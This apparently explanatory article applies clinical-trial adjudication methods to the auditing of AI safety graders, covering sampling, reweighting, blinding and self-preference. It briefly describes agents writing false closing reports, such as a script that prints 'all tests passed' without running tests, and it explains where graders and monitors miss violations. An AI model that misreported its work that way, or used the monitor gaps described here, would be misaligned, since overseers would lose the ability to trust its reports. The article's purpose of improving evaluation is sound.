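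For example, suppose that 5% of each model's outputs are violations. The old grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. The new one catches 90% but wrongly flags 4%. The reported rates are

old: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 4.95%

new: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.30%

The new model appears about two-thirds worse, although the two models are equally safe.

Real graders can differ by more than this. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from four open models, using three techniques meant to get past the models' refusals. HarmBench's grader counted 33.3% of the attempts as successful, Llama Guard 39.6% and GPT-4o 42.9%. Switching from HarmBench's grader to GPT-4o would have raised the success rate by almost ten points with no change in the responses.

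Prompts meant to be equivalent can define the event differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the same grader three versions of its instructions, and all three produced the same label for only 75.1% of responses. One version had a different rule for responses that refuse and then comply, so it changed the definition as well as the wording.

This problem is easier to fix in an evaluation than in a trial if the researchers kept the transcripts. They can run the new grader on the old model's outputs and compare both models under one standard. They can also run each new version of the grader on a fixed set of transcripts with human labels, much as the FDA suggests testing readers with known images. Regrading makes the comparison consistent, but researchers need the human labels to tell whether the new grader is more accurate.

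### Disagreements that start with the definition

Park and colleagues also audited 240 responses by hand. Two of them independently labelled each response as safe, ambiguous or partial, or harmful. They agreed on 193 and settled the other 47 together. The final labels were 74 safe, 108 ambiguous or partial, and 58 harmful, so only 132 responses had a clear label.

The graders had to label every ambiguous response either harmful or harmless. The harmful share of the sample is 24% if ambiguous responses count as harmless and 69% if they count as harmful. Neither figure estimates the true success rate, because the researchers deliberately included many responses on which the graders disagreed, which probably also raised the share of ambiguous responses.

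However, unclear definitions do not explain every error. On the 132 responses that the two researchers considered clear, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times, Llama Guard 102 times and HarmBench's grader 88 times. The graders would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found a problem with one label in particular. One person labelled 105 responses from three leading models, using the same six labels as the grader:

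| Human label | Responses | Grader agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation (treating outside text as data, not instructions) | 4 | 0 |

The person did not use the sixth label. Overall agreement was 68.6%, or 86% excluding the responses that the person labelled safe help. The grader labelled 15 of the 22 disputed safe-help responses as compliance.

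A later AI-assisted review of those 15 found errors in both the human and the automated labels. In seven, the model had given information without any visible limit, which was not enough to count as safe help. In five, it had declined part of the request and offered an alternative, so the human label fitted the rubric. In one of these five, the model declined to reproduce a long passage from a book and summarised it instead. The other three were hard to settle without the original request.

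The case file did not include the requests, so neither the person nor the grader had seen them. But the definition of safe help depends on whether full compliance would have been unsafe, which a reviewer often cannot tell from the response alone. Better instructions might have resolved some of the disagreements, but resolving others required a fuller case file.

The two physicians who checked the health-record study's grader applied different standards. The strict one required an answer to match the reference completely in substance, while the lenient one required only the core to match. The grader's kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one. For example, the lenient physician gave credit to an answer that named one cancer screening test when the reference listed five, but the strict physician did not.

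The grader's prompt defined a correct answer as one that "substantially agrees" with the reference, which can be read strictly or leniently. The study reasonably treats the strict standard as the relevant one because its purpose was to find failures. The 0.957 therefore measures how well the grader applies that standard, not whether the standard is right. A strict rule isn't always better, since events that don't meet it may still affect a patient's prognosis.

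A charter would specify how many of the five screening tests an answer must name. For safety grading, it would specify how to label responses that refuse but reveal something useful, or comply but leave out a crucial step. Where the rule is debatable, evaluators can keep "partial" as a separate label and report the result twice, once counting those cases as events and once not.

### When the model writes its own file

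A clear definition is of little use if the evidence in the case file is unreliable. In a trial, hospital staff note the patient's symptoms, order tests and write up treatment. Trial staff then use these records to prepare the case file for the committee. The patient's own account is only one part of the file, which also includes evidence such as blood results and scans.

An AI agent, by contrast, writes much of its own transcript, including the plans, the commands, the explanations and usually the closing report of what it did. If the agent reports that it checked a patient's potassium before ordering a drug, someone still has to verify that claim. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge a similar limit in their labels. A model can claim in its response that it put higher-priority instructions first without having done so, and a grader that sees only the response cannot tell.

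Hospital records have a milder form of this problem. Seltzer and colleagues warn that doctors may misjudge complications in their own patients, that fear of liability can affect what they report, and that payment rules can influence a discharge diagnosis. A surgeon's note about a complication of their own operation is probably the closest clinical equivalent to an agent's closing report. A charter can reduce the committee's reliance on such notes by requiring the scan or the laboratory result.

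By the same reasoning, an agent's case file should contain:

- the user's request and any standing instructions, which show what the agent had permission to do;
- a log of every tool call, with its inputs, result and time, which the surrounding software records where the agent cannot edit it;
- the state of the system before and after the run, including files, database entries, permissions and sent messages;
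- the reason the run ended, such as completion, a time limit or a block;
- the agent's own account, marked as a claim.

The log and the final state reveal different failures. If an agent skips a laboratory check, as in Ghafouri's altered runs, but happens to order the right drug, the final patient record may look correct, while the log shows the check never took place. The log may also show that an agent sent a command to restore a deleted file when the final state shows that the file is still missing.

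Even a tool log can contain the agent's own claims. An agent can write a script that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, and the log will accurately record that message. To find out whether the software works, someone has to run the tests separately on the final version. The people who audit the grader need those results too. If they see only what the grader saw, the same false report can mislead both, and their agreement will make the grader look more reliable than it is.

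## Choosing which cases people review

People can read only a fraction of the transcripts in a large evaluation, so the choice of cases determines which grader errors they can find. Many clinical trials use a two-stage design, where the site investigator screens every patient and the endpoint committee reviews only the suspected events. AI evaluations do the same when an automated grader labels every transcript and people read the ones it flags, as CAISI's staff did when they searched for cheating. This saves a lot of reading, but nobody checks the cases that the first assessor did not flag.

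### The error rates of two-stage review

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, derived the error rates of this design for two assessors whose errors are independent. Let φ₁ and θ₁ be the false-positive and false-negative rates of the first assessor, and φ₂ and θ₂ those of the expert. A non-event enters the count only if both assessors get it wrong:

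φ = φ₁φ₂

A true event drops out if the first assessor misses it, or if the first assessor catches it and the expert then misses it:

θ = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁)θ₂ = θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂

Two-stage review therefore produces no more false positives than either assessor would alone, and no fewer false negatives.

In a trial, the main concern is the difference between treatments. If the error rates are the same in both arms, the measured difference in event rates equals the true difference multiplied by (1 − φ − θ). With both rates at 15%, for example, a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. The two kinds of error do equal damage in this formula, so two-stage review is as good as sending everything to the expert only when

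φ₂(1 − φ₁) ≥ θ₁(1 − θ₂).

The left side is the reduction in the false-positive rate, and the right side is the increase in the false-negative rate. In one set of simulations, Kahan and colleagues assumed error rates of 5% for the expert and a false-positive rate of 10% for the site. With those values, full expert review is the better choice if the site misses more than 4.7% of events.

Kahan and colleagues see a contradiction in the design, which assumes that sites are too unreliable to establish that an event occurred but reliable enough to establish that none did. They propose a very low referral threshold, under which sites refer every case unless they can definitely rule out an event. This reduces θ₁ but requires experts to read more cases, and it only works if the first assessor can recognise a definite non-event.

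### An example with 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which are violations. The grader misses 20% of the violations and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless transcripts, so it flags 160 violations and 980 harmless transcripts. People review these 1,140 cases. They miss 5% of the violations and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless transcripts, which leaves 152 real violations and about 10 false ones. The reported total is 162 violations, or 1.6% of transcripts, when the true rate is 2%. The grader missed 40 violations and the reviewers missed 8, for a total of 48, or 24% of the real violations. The formula gives the same result, 0.20 + 0.05 − (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.24.

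The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, people read every transcript. In the other, the grader has a lower threshold, so it misses only 5% of violations but flags 30% of harmless transcripts.

| | People read | Real violations confirmed | Harmless transcripts confirmed | Total reported | Share of a true difference preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10,000 | 190 | 98 | 288 | 94% |
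| Flagged, original threshold | 1,140 | 152 | 10 | 162 | 76% |
| Flagged, lower threshold | 3,130 | 181 | 29 | 210 | 90% |

The last column is 1 − φ − θ, and reading everything scores best on it. With these reviewers and this false-positive rate, two-stage review could match that score only if the grader missed no more than about 1% of violations. The lower threshold recovers most of the loss, but people have to read nearly three times as many transcripts.

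However, having people read every transcript gives a worse estimate of one model's violation rate than screening first. Harmless transcripts are so common that a 1% false-positive rate produces 98 false violations and raises the reported rate to 2.9%. Screening removes most of the harmless transcripts before people can mislabel them. Kahan and colleagues simulated an event rate of about 50%, at which this problem is much smaller. People designing an evaluation of rare violations therefore have to decide whether they mainly want to compare models or estimate a rate.

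These results also assume that the grader's and reviewers' errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same misleading closing report can fool both. In the extreme case, all 98 harmless transcripts that people would wrongly confirm are among the 980 that the grader wrongly flagged, and all 10 violations they would miss are among the 40 that the grader missed. People would then confirm 258 violations (160 real and 98 false) instead of 162, although neither the grader nor the reviewers had become less accurate overall.

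### Auditing the unflagged cases

The grader in the example left 8,860 transcripts unflagged, and 40 of them are violations. People can discover these violations only by reading unflagged transcripts. If they read a random 300, the chance that the sample contains no violations is about (8,820/8,860)³⁰⁰, or 26%. They would need to read roughly 660 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts were violations, a random 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of 300 cannot rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 89 missed violations among the 8,860 unflagged transcripts. Since the grader caught 160, it would have missed 36% of all violations.

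Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the estimate. A random sample of 300 transcripts contains one or two real violations on average, but reviewers with a 1% false-positive rate would also label about three harmless transcripts as violations. Scaling up their count would give an estimate of about 126 hidden violations instead of 40. Every apparent violation in this kind of audit therefore needs a second, careful reading.

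### How trials look for unreported events

Trials search for missed events with triggers, which are signs in the data that send a patient's file to the committee whatever the site reported. They rarely rely on random samples to find these events.

The PURSUIT trial tested eptifibatide, a drug that prevents clotting, in 10,948 patients with acute coronary syndromes. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*, by Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, describes a program that searched every patient's data and selected those with at least one of the following: raised cardiac enzymes, a suspicious electrocardiogram, renewed symptoms of poor blood flow to the heart, an urgent procedure to restore that flow, or a site's report of a heart attack. The program selected 5,005 patients (46%), and the committee decided that 1,415 of them had had a heart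 attack after enrolment.

Sites had reported only 599 of those 1,415 heart attacks, along with 167 others that the committee rejected. A committee that reviewed only the sites' reports would therefore have counted 599 heart attacks and missed the other 816. Mahaffey and colleagues point out that such a committee can only match or lower the sites' event rate. Similarly, people who read only what a grader flags can remove violations from the count but can't add any.

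The 816 extra events call for some caution. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues (2001) reviewed them in *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* and found that a third were enzyme rises with no symptoms and no change on the electrocardiogram. Another quarter followed bypass surgery. Doctors are often reluctant to call such rises heart attacks, and they concede that the trial's definition may have been too inclusive. Even so, many of the missed events were evidently clinically important, since 12.6% of the patients whose heart attack only the committee identified died within six months, compared with 3.8% of those who, site and committee agreed, had not had one.

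Other searches have found much less. In the ADVANCE diabetes trial, staff searched all the reported serious events and follow-up data, including laboratory values. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that this search added only 48 of the 2,125 patients with a primary outcome (2.3%). PURSUIT's search probably found more partly because its patients were already in hospital with a heart problem, which makes heart attacks harder to recognise. PURSUIT also collected enzyme results from nearly everyone, so its program had evidence that did not depend on a site suspecting a heart attack.

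ADVANCE found more cases by having its committee review every death, whatever cause the site had given. Of the 542 deaths the committee classified as cardiovascular, sites had attributed 95 to other or unknown causes. The linagliptin trials also sent all deaths for adjudication, along with any event on a list of trigger terms fixed in advance.

Some trials use sources outside the site. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* combines death and cancer registrations, hospital admissions, general practice records, and reports from patients and doctors. A potential event in any of these sources leads to adjudication.

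The GLOBAL LEADERS trial compared drug regimens after coronary stent placement and had planned to count only the events that sites reported. GLASSY added a committee and a search of the report forms for 7,585 of the trial's patients. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (Leonardi, 2021) reports that 377 of the 2,103 confirmed events (18%) were found only through the search, and most of these were bleeds.

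The committee confirmed 87% of the cases that GLASSY's search found, compared with 28% of those that PURSUIT's program selected. Leonardi treats the high figure as a sign of efficiency, and it is high partly because a cardiologist had already removed obvious non-events. But a confirmation rate this high may also mean that the search threshold was too high and excluded real events just below it.

Evaluators can build triggers for human review from records that do not depend on the grader's reading of the transcript. For an agent, a trigger might be a deleted file, a change in permissions or a message to an outside address. For a chatbot, a crude keyword rule might be enough. A trigger can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as CAISI's over-sensitive early graders were.

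### Random and stratified samples

Triggers find violations the grader missed but do not show how many remain undetected. Estimating the grader's error rates requires a sample in which every transcript had a known chance of selection.

The simplest choice is a random sample of all transcripts. In the running example, 300 random transcripts would contain about six violations, of which the grader would have missed one. The results need no adjustment, but six violations are too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity precisely.

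A verdict-stratified sample takes a fixed number of transcripts from each of the grader's labels. Suppose people read 150 flagged transcripts and 150 unflagged ones. The 150 flagged transcripts will contain about 21 violations, enough for a rough estimate of how often the grader's flags are right. But flagged transcripts make up half of this sample and only 11% of the evaluation, so the researchers have to weight each transcript by the total number with its label divided by the number sampled with that label. Each flagged transcript then counts as 1,140/150 = 7.6 transcripts, and each unflagged one as 8,860/150 ≈ 59.

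If the people label everything correctly, the expected results are:

| | Raw sample | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 80% |
| Specificity | 54% | 90% |
| Precision | 14% | 14% |

The raw sample makes the grader look much better at catching violations than it is, because it contains few of the unflagged transcripts where the missed violations are. It also makes the grader's specificity look much worse than it is, because it contains so many false alarms. Precision stays the same because it depends only on the flagged transcripts.

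Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. A sample of 150 unflagged transcripts contains an average of 0.7 violations, so it will usually contain none or one. If it contains none, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If it contains one, the estimate falls to about 73%, because reweighting counts that one violation as 59.

GLASSY's published accuracy figures have the same bias. Leonardi compared sites with the committee only on the cases that the committee reviewed, all of which had looked suspicious to someone. The committee rejected 149 of the suspected bleeds, and sites had correctly left only 20 of those unreported, so the sites' specificity was 13%. However, at least 5,864 of the 7,585 patients never had a suspected bleed. If sites were right about those patients, their specificity was about 98%. The low figure reflects how cases reached the committee more than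 how well sites recognise a patient who has not bled.

### Reweighting in MUSE

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a safety grader before and after reweighting. MUSE is a platform for testing whether attackers can get a model to help with harmful requests sent as text, images, audio or video. GPT-5.2 grades each response as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive.

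A random sample would have been mostly refusals, so the researchers stratified by the grader's label. They took 50 responses labelled compliance, 50 labelled partial compliance and 40 with any of the other three labels. They added 30 responses that had no label because a content filter had blocked the grader. People judged all 30 to be refusals or non-responses. This is reassuring, but with a sample of only 30, nearly 10% of such unlabelled responses could still be something else.

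On the 140 responses with both labels, the agreement was:

| Boundary | Kappa, raw | Kappa, reweighted | Accuracy, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance against everything else | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Full or partial compliance against the rest | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

An accuracy of 0.98 sounds excellent, but precision for compliance was only 0.58: people agreed with 29 of the grader's 50 compliance labels. Both figures can be true because full compliance is rare. Per 1,000 responses, the following counts fit the published accuracy, kappa and precision:

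| | People: compliance | People: other |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: compliance | 21 | 15 |
| Grader: other | 5 | 959 |

A grader that never used the compliance label would be right on 974 of these 1,000 responses, so the accuracy of 0.98 is barely better.

Wang and colleagues also report a recall (sensitivity) of 0.94 for compliance, but this comes from the raw sample. Reweighting the counts above gives about 0.8. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two responses that people labelled as compliance but the grader did not.

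Some of the disagreement comes from the definition. Two people who labelled the same 50 responses had a kappa of only 0.56 for full compliance. The researchers therefore prefer to count full and partial compliance together when they summarise an attack's success, so that disagreements between those two labels don't affect the result.

The sample also doesn't quite match the main result, because people review single responses while MUSE reports the share of attacks that succeed. An attack can run for ten turns, and it ends in success as soon as the grader labels one response as compliance, so one response wrongly labeled as compliance is enough to change the outcome. To check the reported success rates directly, people would have to review a sample of whole attacks.

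### Sampling disagreements

Another way to save effort is to run two graders and have people read only the cases on which they differ, since at least one grader must be wrong about each. Before choosing GPT-5.2, Wang and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o on 190 responses. The two graders differed on whether 14 of these were full compliance, and each time only GPT-4o applied that label. Having people read those 14 responses would have provided much of the evidence needed to tell which grader was closer to human judgement. The researchers chose GPT-5.2 because it was stricter about what counted as compliance, and because GPT-4o was also serving as the attacker and was one of the models under test. The later human check suggests that even GPT-5.2 applied the compliance label too often.

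Disagreements can also reveal an unclear rule, as they did for CAISI. When the researchers compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, a classifier from a different model family, most of the responses that the two graded differently were partial compliance framed as fiction or role-play.

But a sample of disagreements contains none of the errors that the graders share. Shared errors can be common. On covert requests in *SciIntBench*, both graders contradicted the human majority on about a fifth of responses. The PURSUIT trial checked for the same problem among its physicians. A verdict was usually final if two reviewers agreed on it, but the trial sent 10% of the agreed cases to the full committee without revealing the earlier verdict, and the committee found no inconsistencies.

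Decisions made by software need the same check. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* (Pedersen, Stengaard and colleagues, 2018) describes a Danish trial in which a program automatically accepts well-documented events and the committee checks at least 10% of them. Because this check covers only accepted events, it cannot reveal events the program missed.

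An evaluation can combine the two approaches by having people read every disagreement and a random tenth of the agreements. Suppose two graders label 1,000 transcripts and disagree on 60. People read those 60 and find the main grader wrong on 25. They also read 94 of the 940 agreed cases and find three errors. Each of those three counts as ten, so the estimate is 25 + 30 = 55 errors, or 5.5% of the transcripts. The raw error rate among the 154 cases they read is 18%, which greatly overstates the rate across all 1,000. Reading only the disagreements would have revealed 25 errors, fewer than half of the estimated total, and reweighting could not have corrected the estimate because the agreed cases had no chance of selection.

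## Blinding, and independence from the developer

A trial can blind its adjudicators to the patient's treatment, the site investigator's verdict and each other's votes. An adjudicator who knows the treatment may favour one arm of the trial. One who knows the site's verdict may repeat the site's mistake, and one who has seen a colleague's vote may follow it instead of making an independent judgement.

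Adjudicators' votes are easy to hide from each other, and POINT did so by having its two adjudicators classify each event alone. The site's verdict is harder to hide because a file usually reaches the committee only when someone suspects an event. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded with unblinded assessors but excluded endpoint committees, because they often know the earlier assessment or see only the events that sites reported.

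### How trials redact a case file

*Oral versus intravenous antibiotic treatment for bone and joint infections (OVIVA)* is the protocol of an open-label trial. Its researchers thought it unethical to give patients a long course of intravenous placebo, so patients and hospital staff knew who was taking tablets. If a patient's treatment may have failed, a committee reviews the patient's notes with personal details removed, along with anything that might indicate which antibiotic the patient received or how it was given.

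Someone who does not judge the case has to blind the documents. In *Propranolol for familial cerebral cavernous malformation (Treat_CCM)*, trained staff at the study's central office do this. The protocol also keeps treatment information out of the electronic forms unless it is needed there.

A trial can avoid some redaction by recording the information the adjudicator needs separately from the start. *Comparison of efficacy of a 7-day versus a 14-day course*, a protocol for a trial of antibiotics in newborns with sepsis, uses a form with a detachable part that describes the baby's later illness and carries a serial number, but no name or treatment group. Only this part goes to the adjudicator, who decides whether the infection has probably returned and can ask the hospital for more anonymised details. This is safer than deleting clues from a full record, because someone deleting them could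 miss one.

The evidence itself can reveal which treatment a patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors had clearly learned the treatment, for example because a radiograph showed ceramic material that only the experimental group had received. Side effects can also reveal the treatment, even in a double-blind trial, as Dello Russo and Navarra (2022) point out in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*.

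Laboratory values can also reveal which treatment a patient received. In a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug, a steep fall in cholesterol strongly suggests that the patient received the drug. The good clinical practice guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, allows a protocol to limit investigators' access to data such as central laboratory results to protect blinding. A committee can leave out results it doesn't need. If it needs a scan that would reveal the treatment, a separate specialist could read the scan and pass on only the relevant finding.

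### What happens when assessors know the treatment

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 randomised trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. For each trial they calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure twice, once from each set of assessments. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the experimental group by the odds in the control group. They then calculated

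ratio of odds ratios = OR(unblinded) / OR(blinded).

A value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the experimental treatment look better. The pooled value was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so on average the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

The total counts show how this happened:

| Failures counted | Experimental groups | Control groups |
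|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessors | 649 | 686 |
| Unblinded assessors | 421 | 563 |

Unblinded assessors counted fewer failures than blinded ones did, by 35% in the experimental groups and 18% in the control groups. The error was differential, so it distorted the comparison between treatments.

In half of the trials, reclassifying 3% of the patients or fewer would have removed this bias. In an invented trial with 100 patients in each arm, blinded assessors find 40 failures on the experimental treatment and 50 in the control group. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. If unblinded assessors call six of the 40 failures successes, the odds ratio drops to (34/66) / (50/50), or 0.52. The two sets of assessors still agree on 97% of patients. A grader that agrees with people on 97% of transcripts could therefore still distort a comparison between two models if most of its errors favour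 one of them.

The average ratio of 0.64 is a poor guide to the bias in any single trial. Ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average as a correction factor. The bias looked larger for the most subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), although chance could explain that difference.

A newer review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller effect. It pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared assessors within the same trials, and got a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). The review rates this as moderate-certainty evidence.

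Studies that compare blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials often find no difference in results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four of these studies and found a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, explains that such comparisons are less reliable because trials that use blinding may also be larger and better run. The four pooled studies also mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, which leave an assessor little room for bias.

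Some of the contrary evidence withstands these objections. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials after matching them on other characteristics. Unblinded assessors made no difference to the estimated harms (ratio 1.00, 0.94 to 1.07), even for subjective outcomes. But trials in which patients or care providers knew the treatment reported lower odds of harm. Knowing the treatment can affect which symptoms people mention or record, and a blinded assessor cannot recover symptoms that were left out of the file.

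Assessors who know which treatment a patient received can bias a subjective outcome, but they don't always do so. Many open trials don't blind their assessors, according to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* examined 8,656 judgements in systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. In 63% of them, the reviewers' comments left it unclear whether the trial had managed to blind its assessors.

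### Why two reviews of cancer trials disagree

In many cancer trials, local doctors and blinded central reviewers both assess the patients' scans. Dello Russo and Navarra found that local doctors overestimated the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear. Across 42 treatment groups in late-stage trials, the local rate was on average 1.20 times the central rate.

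*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found no overestimate in 74 reports of randomised trials, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09).

Dello Russo and Navarra compared local and central response rates within each treatment group, while Funada and colleagues compared local and central estimates of one treatment's benefit over another. If central reviewers find response rates of 30% on a new drug and 20% on the old one, and local doctors inflate both by a fifth, to 36% and 24%, the odds ratio rises only from 1.71 to 1.78, about 4%. Dello Russo and Navarra got a similar result when they calculated odds ratios for the four trials that reported them. Local doctors' estimates were 1.04 times the central ones, and the confidence interval included 1.

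In a trial with no control group, nothing offsets the inflation. An earlier analysis by the same group found that local doctors were again too optimistic across 20 mid-stage trials, most of which gave every patient the same treatment.

Funada and colleagues found a slight bias in progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Local doctors' estimates favoured the new drug by about 5%. The true bias may be larger, because many trials that used both kinds of assessor published only one set of results. For response rates, 74 of 136 reports gave both. Sponsors may be less willing to publish results that conflict, and central reviewers may sometimes have been influenced by the local doctors' assessments.

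A safety report that gives one model's violation rate is like a trial with no control group, so a lenient grader directly lowers the reported rate.

### Blinding the people who audit a grader

An audit can hide the equivalent information from its human reviewers:

| Hidden item | Risk if reviewers see it | What can still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | They expect better behaviour from a newer model or a favourite developer | Phrasing, layout, or a model that names itself |
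| The safeguard under test | They hope or doubt that it works | Stock refusal messages and cut-off outputs |
| The grader's verdict | They accept it without checking | A batch that contains only flagged outputs |
| The grader's reasoning | A fluent argument persuades them | Highlighted passages, or cases sorted by score |

The newborn trial's detachable form is a good template. Each output gets a random number, reviewers receive the outputs in random order, and someone who doesn't label anything keeps the list that links the numbers to the models and the grader's verdicts. Flagged and unflagged outputs should be mixed together, because reviewers who know that every output was flagged know the grader's verdict.

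Showing reviewers the grader's verdict can badly distort the audit's estimates. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the grader flags 160 of the 200 violations and 980 harmless transcripts. Suppose reviewers read every transcript and would label each one correctly on their own, but accept the grader's verdict without question 30% of the time. They then confirm 294 of the 980 false alarms and find only 28 of the 40 missed violations.

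| | True value | Estimate from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's sensitivity | 160/200 = 80% | 454/482 = 94% |
| Precision of its flags | 160/1,140 = 14% | 454/1,140 = 40% |

The 30% is hypothetical, but accepting verdicts without checking them inflates measured agreement, because each one counts as agreement. The grader's reasoning is still useful for finding unclear rules, so an audit can show it to reviewers after they have locked their first labels. The audit should calculate error rates from those first labels.

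Stock refusal messages are the closest equivalent of the ceramic on the radiograph. If a safeguard replaces every blocked answer with the same sentence, that sentence identifies the safeguard, but the reviewer needs to see it to label the output. When the exact wording doesn't affect the label, a developer could replace the message with a neutral phrase, such as "the system declined".

Evaluators can check whether blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess which model wrote each output. With two equally common models, about 50 of 100 guesses will be right by chance, and more than 60 would suggest that reviewers can tell the models apart. But if one model is known to be much safer, reviewers may be guessing correctly just from how safe the answers are.

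### Graders that share a developer with the model

An output still shows its model's style after the model's name is removed. Models differ in how long their answers are, how they use headings and where they put warnings, and a person who has read hundreds of outputs can learn to recognize these differences. An automated grader may also rate outputs in its own style higher because they are more familiar, whether or not it can identify the source.

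*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* cites earlier research in which models recognised and favoured their own text. It also cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that this self-preference persisted when graders used a rubric with objective criteria, and could shift scores on health questions by several points. In *SciIntBench*, by contrast, the difference was about one percentage point.

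The study's own experiment used 50 health conversations and cut off the second half of the user's last message. A good response would notice the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models answered, and the same four then graded all 200 responses. The table gives the percentage that each grader accepted as appropriate:

| Model that answered | GPT-5.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.8 as grader | Grok 4.3 as grader | Gemini 3.5 Flash as grader |
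|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own responses, while the other three graders accepted an average of 70% of them. Part of that 16-point gap is general leniency, since GPT-5.5's acceptance rate on the other models' responses was also about 5 points above the other graders' average. That leaves about 11 points that leniency does not explain.

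In a regression that adjusted for each grader's leniency and each model's quality, the odds of acceptance were about 42% higher when the grader and the model came from the same provider. To test this result, the study re-estimated the effect for all 24 possible pairings of the four graders with the four models. The real pairing gave the strongest effect, so the p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04. With only four models, the test cannot produce a lower p-value. The separate estimate for GPT-5.5 was too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

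The choice of grader still changed the ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, it graded 14% of its own answers as overconfident and came second of the four models. When only the other three providers' models graded its answers, the rate was 30% and it came third. Removing any single grader from the full panel did not change the panel's ranking.

Each provider supplied only one model, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the provider from familiarity with a style. Switching to another company's grader could remove a preference for the provider, but it may not help if that grader prefers a similar style.

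The study also compared the four graders with two independent clinicians on its blinded sample of 50 responses. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses and the other accepted 70%, while the graders accepted between 66% and 84%. All four graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. How lenient a grader looks therefore depends partly on which clinician it is compared with, since clinicians can reasonably differ on whether to ask questions first or give cautious advice straight away.

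### Graders that see the expected answer

The grader in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* was given the expected behaviour for each test item, and it had produced 18 of the 54 outputs it graded. It still missed most of the important failures. It found three of the seven outputs that broke a policy and none of the 11 that the study's author had labelled as risky. It also labelled ten of the 11 partial successes as full successes.

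The study then graded the same outputs again with two outside models, and ran all three graders both with and without the expected behaviour:

| Grader | Expected behaviour | Agreement on policy compliance | Policy breaches found, of 7 | Partial successes found, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, also one of the graded models | Shown | 88.9% | 3 | 0 |
| | Hidden | 87.0% | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Shown | 72.2% | 5 | 2 |
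| | Hidden | 70.4% | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Shown | 92.6% | 6 | 0 |
| | Hidden | 75.9% | 3 | 0 |

A grader that always answered "compliant" would have scored 85.2%. The outside graders also missed nearly all the partial successes, so self-grading can't fully explain the misses. The experiment can't measure how much self-grading contributed, because the three graders also differ in size and ability.

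Mistral Small scored almost 17 points lower when the expected behaviour was hidden. With only 18 test items, much of that drop could be due to chance. When the study pooled the three graders' results, the estimated drop for Mistral Small shrank to 9.7 points. The average drop across graders was 5.2 points, and both intervals included zero.

One person wrote the items, the expected behaviours and the reference labels, so a grader given the expected behaviour was also given part of the reasoning behind the labels. Higher agreement with those labels would therefore not prove that the graders had become more accurate.

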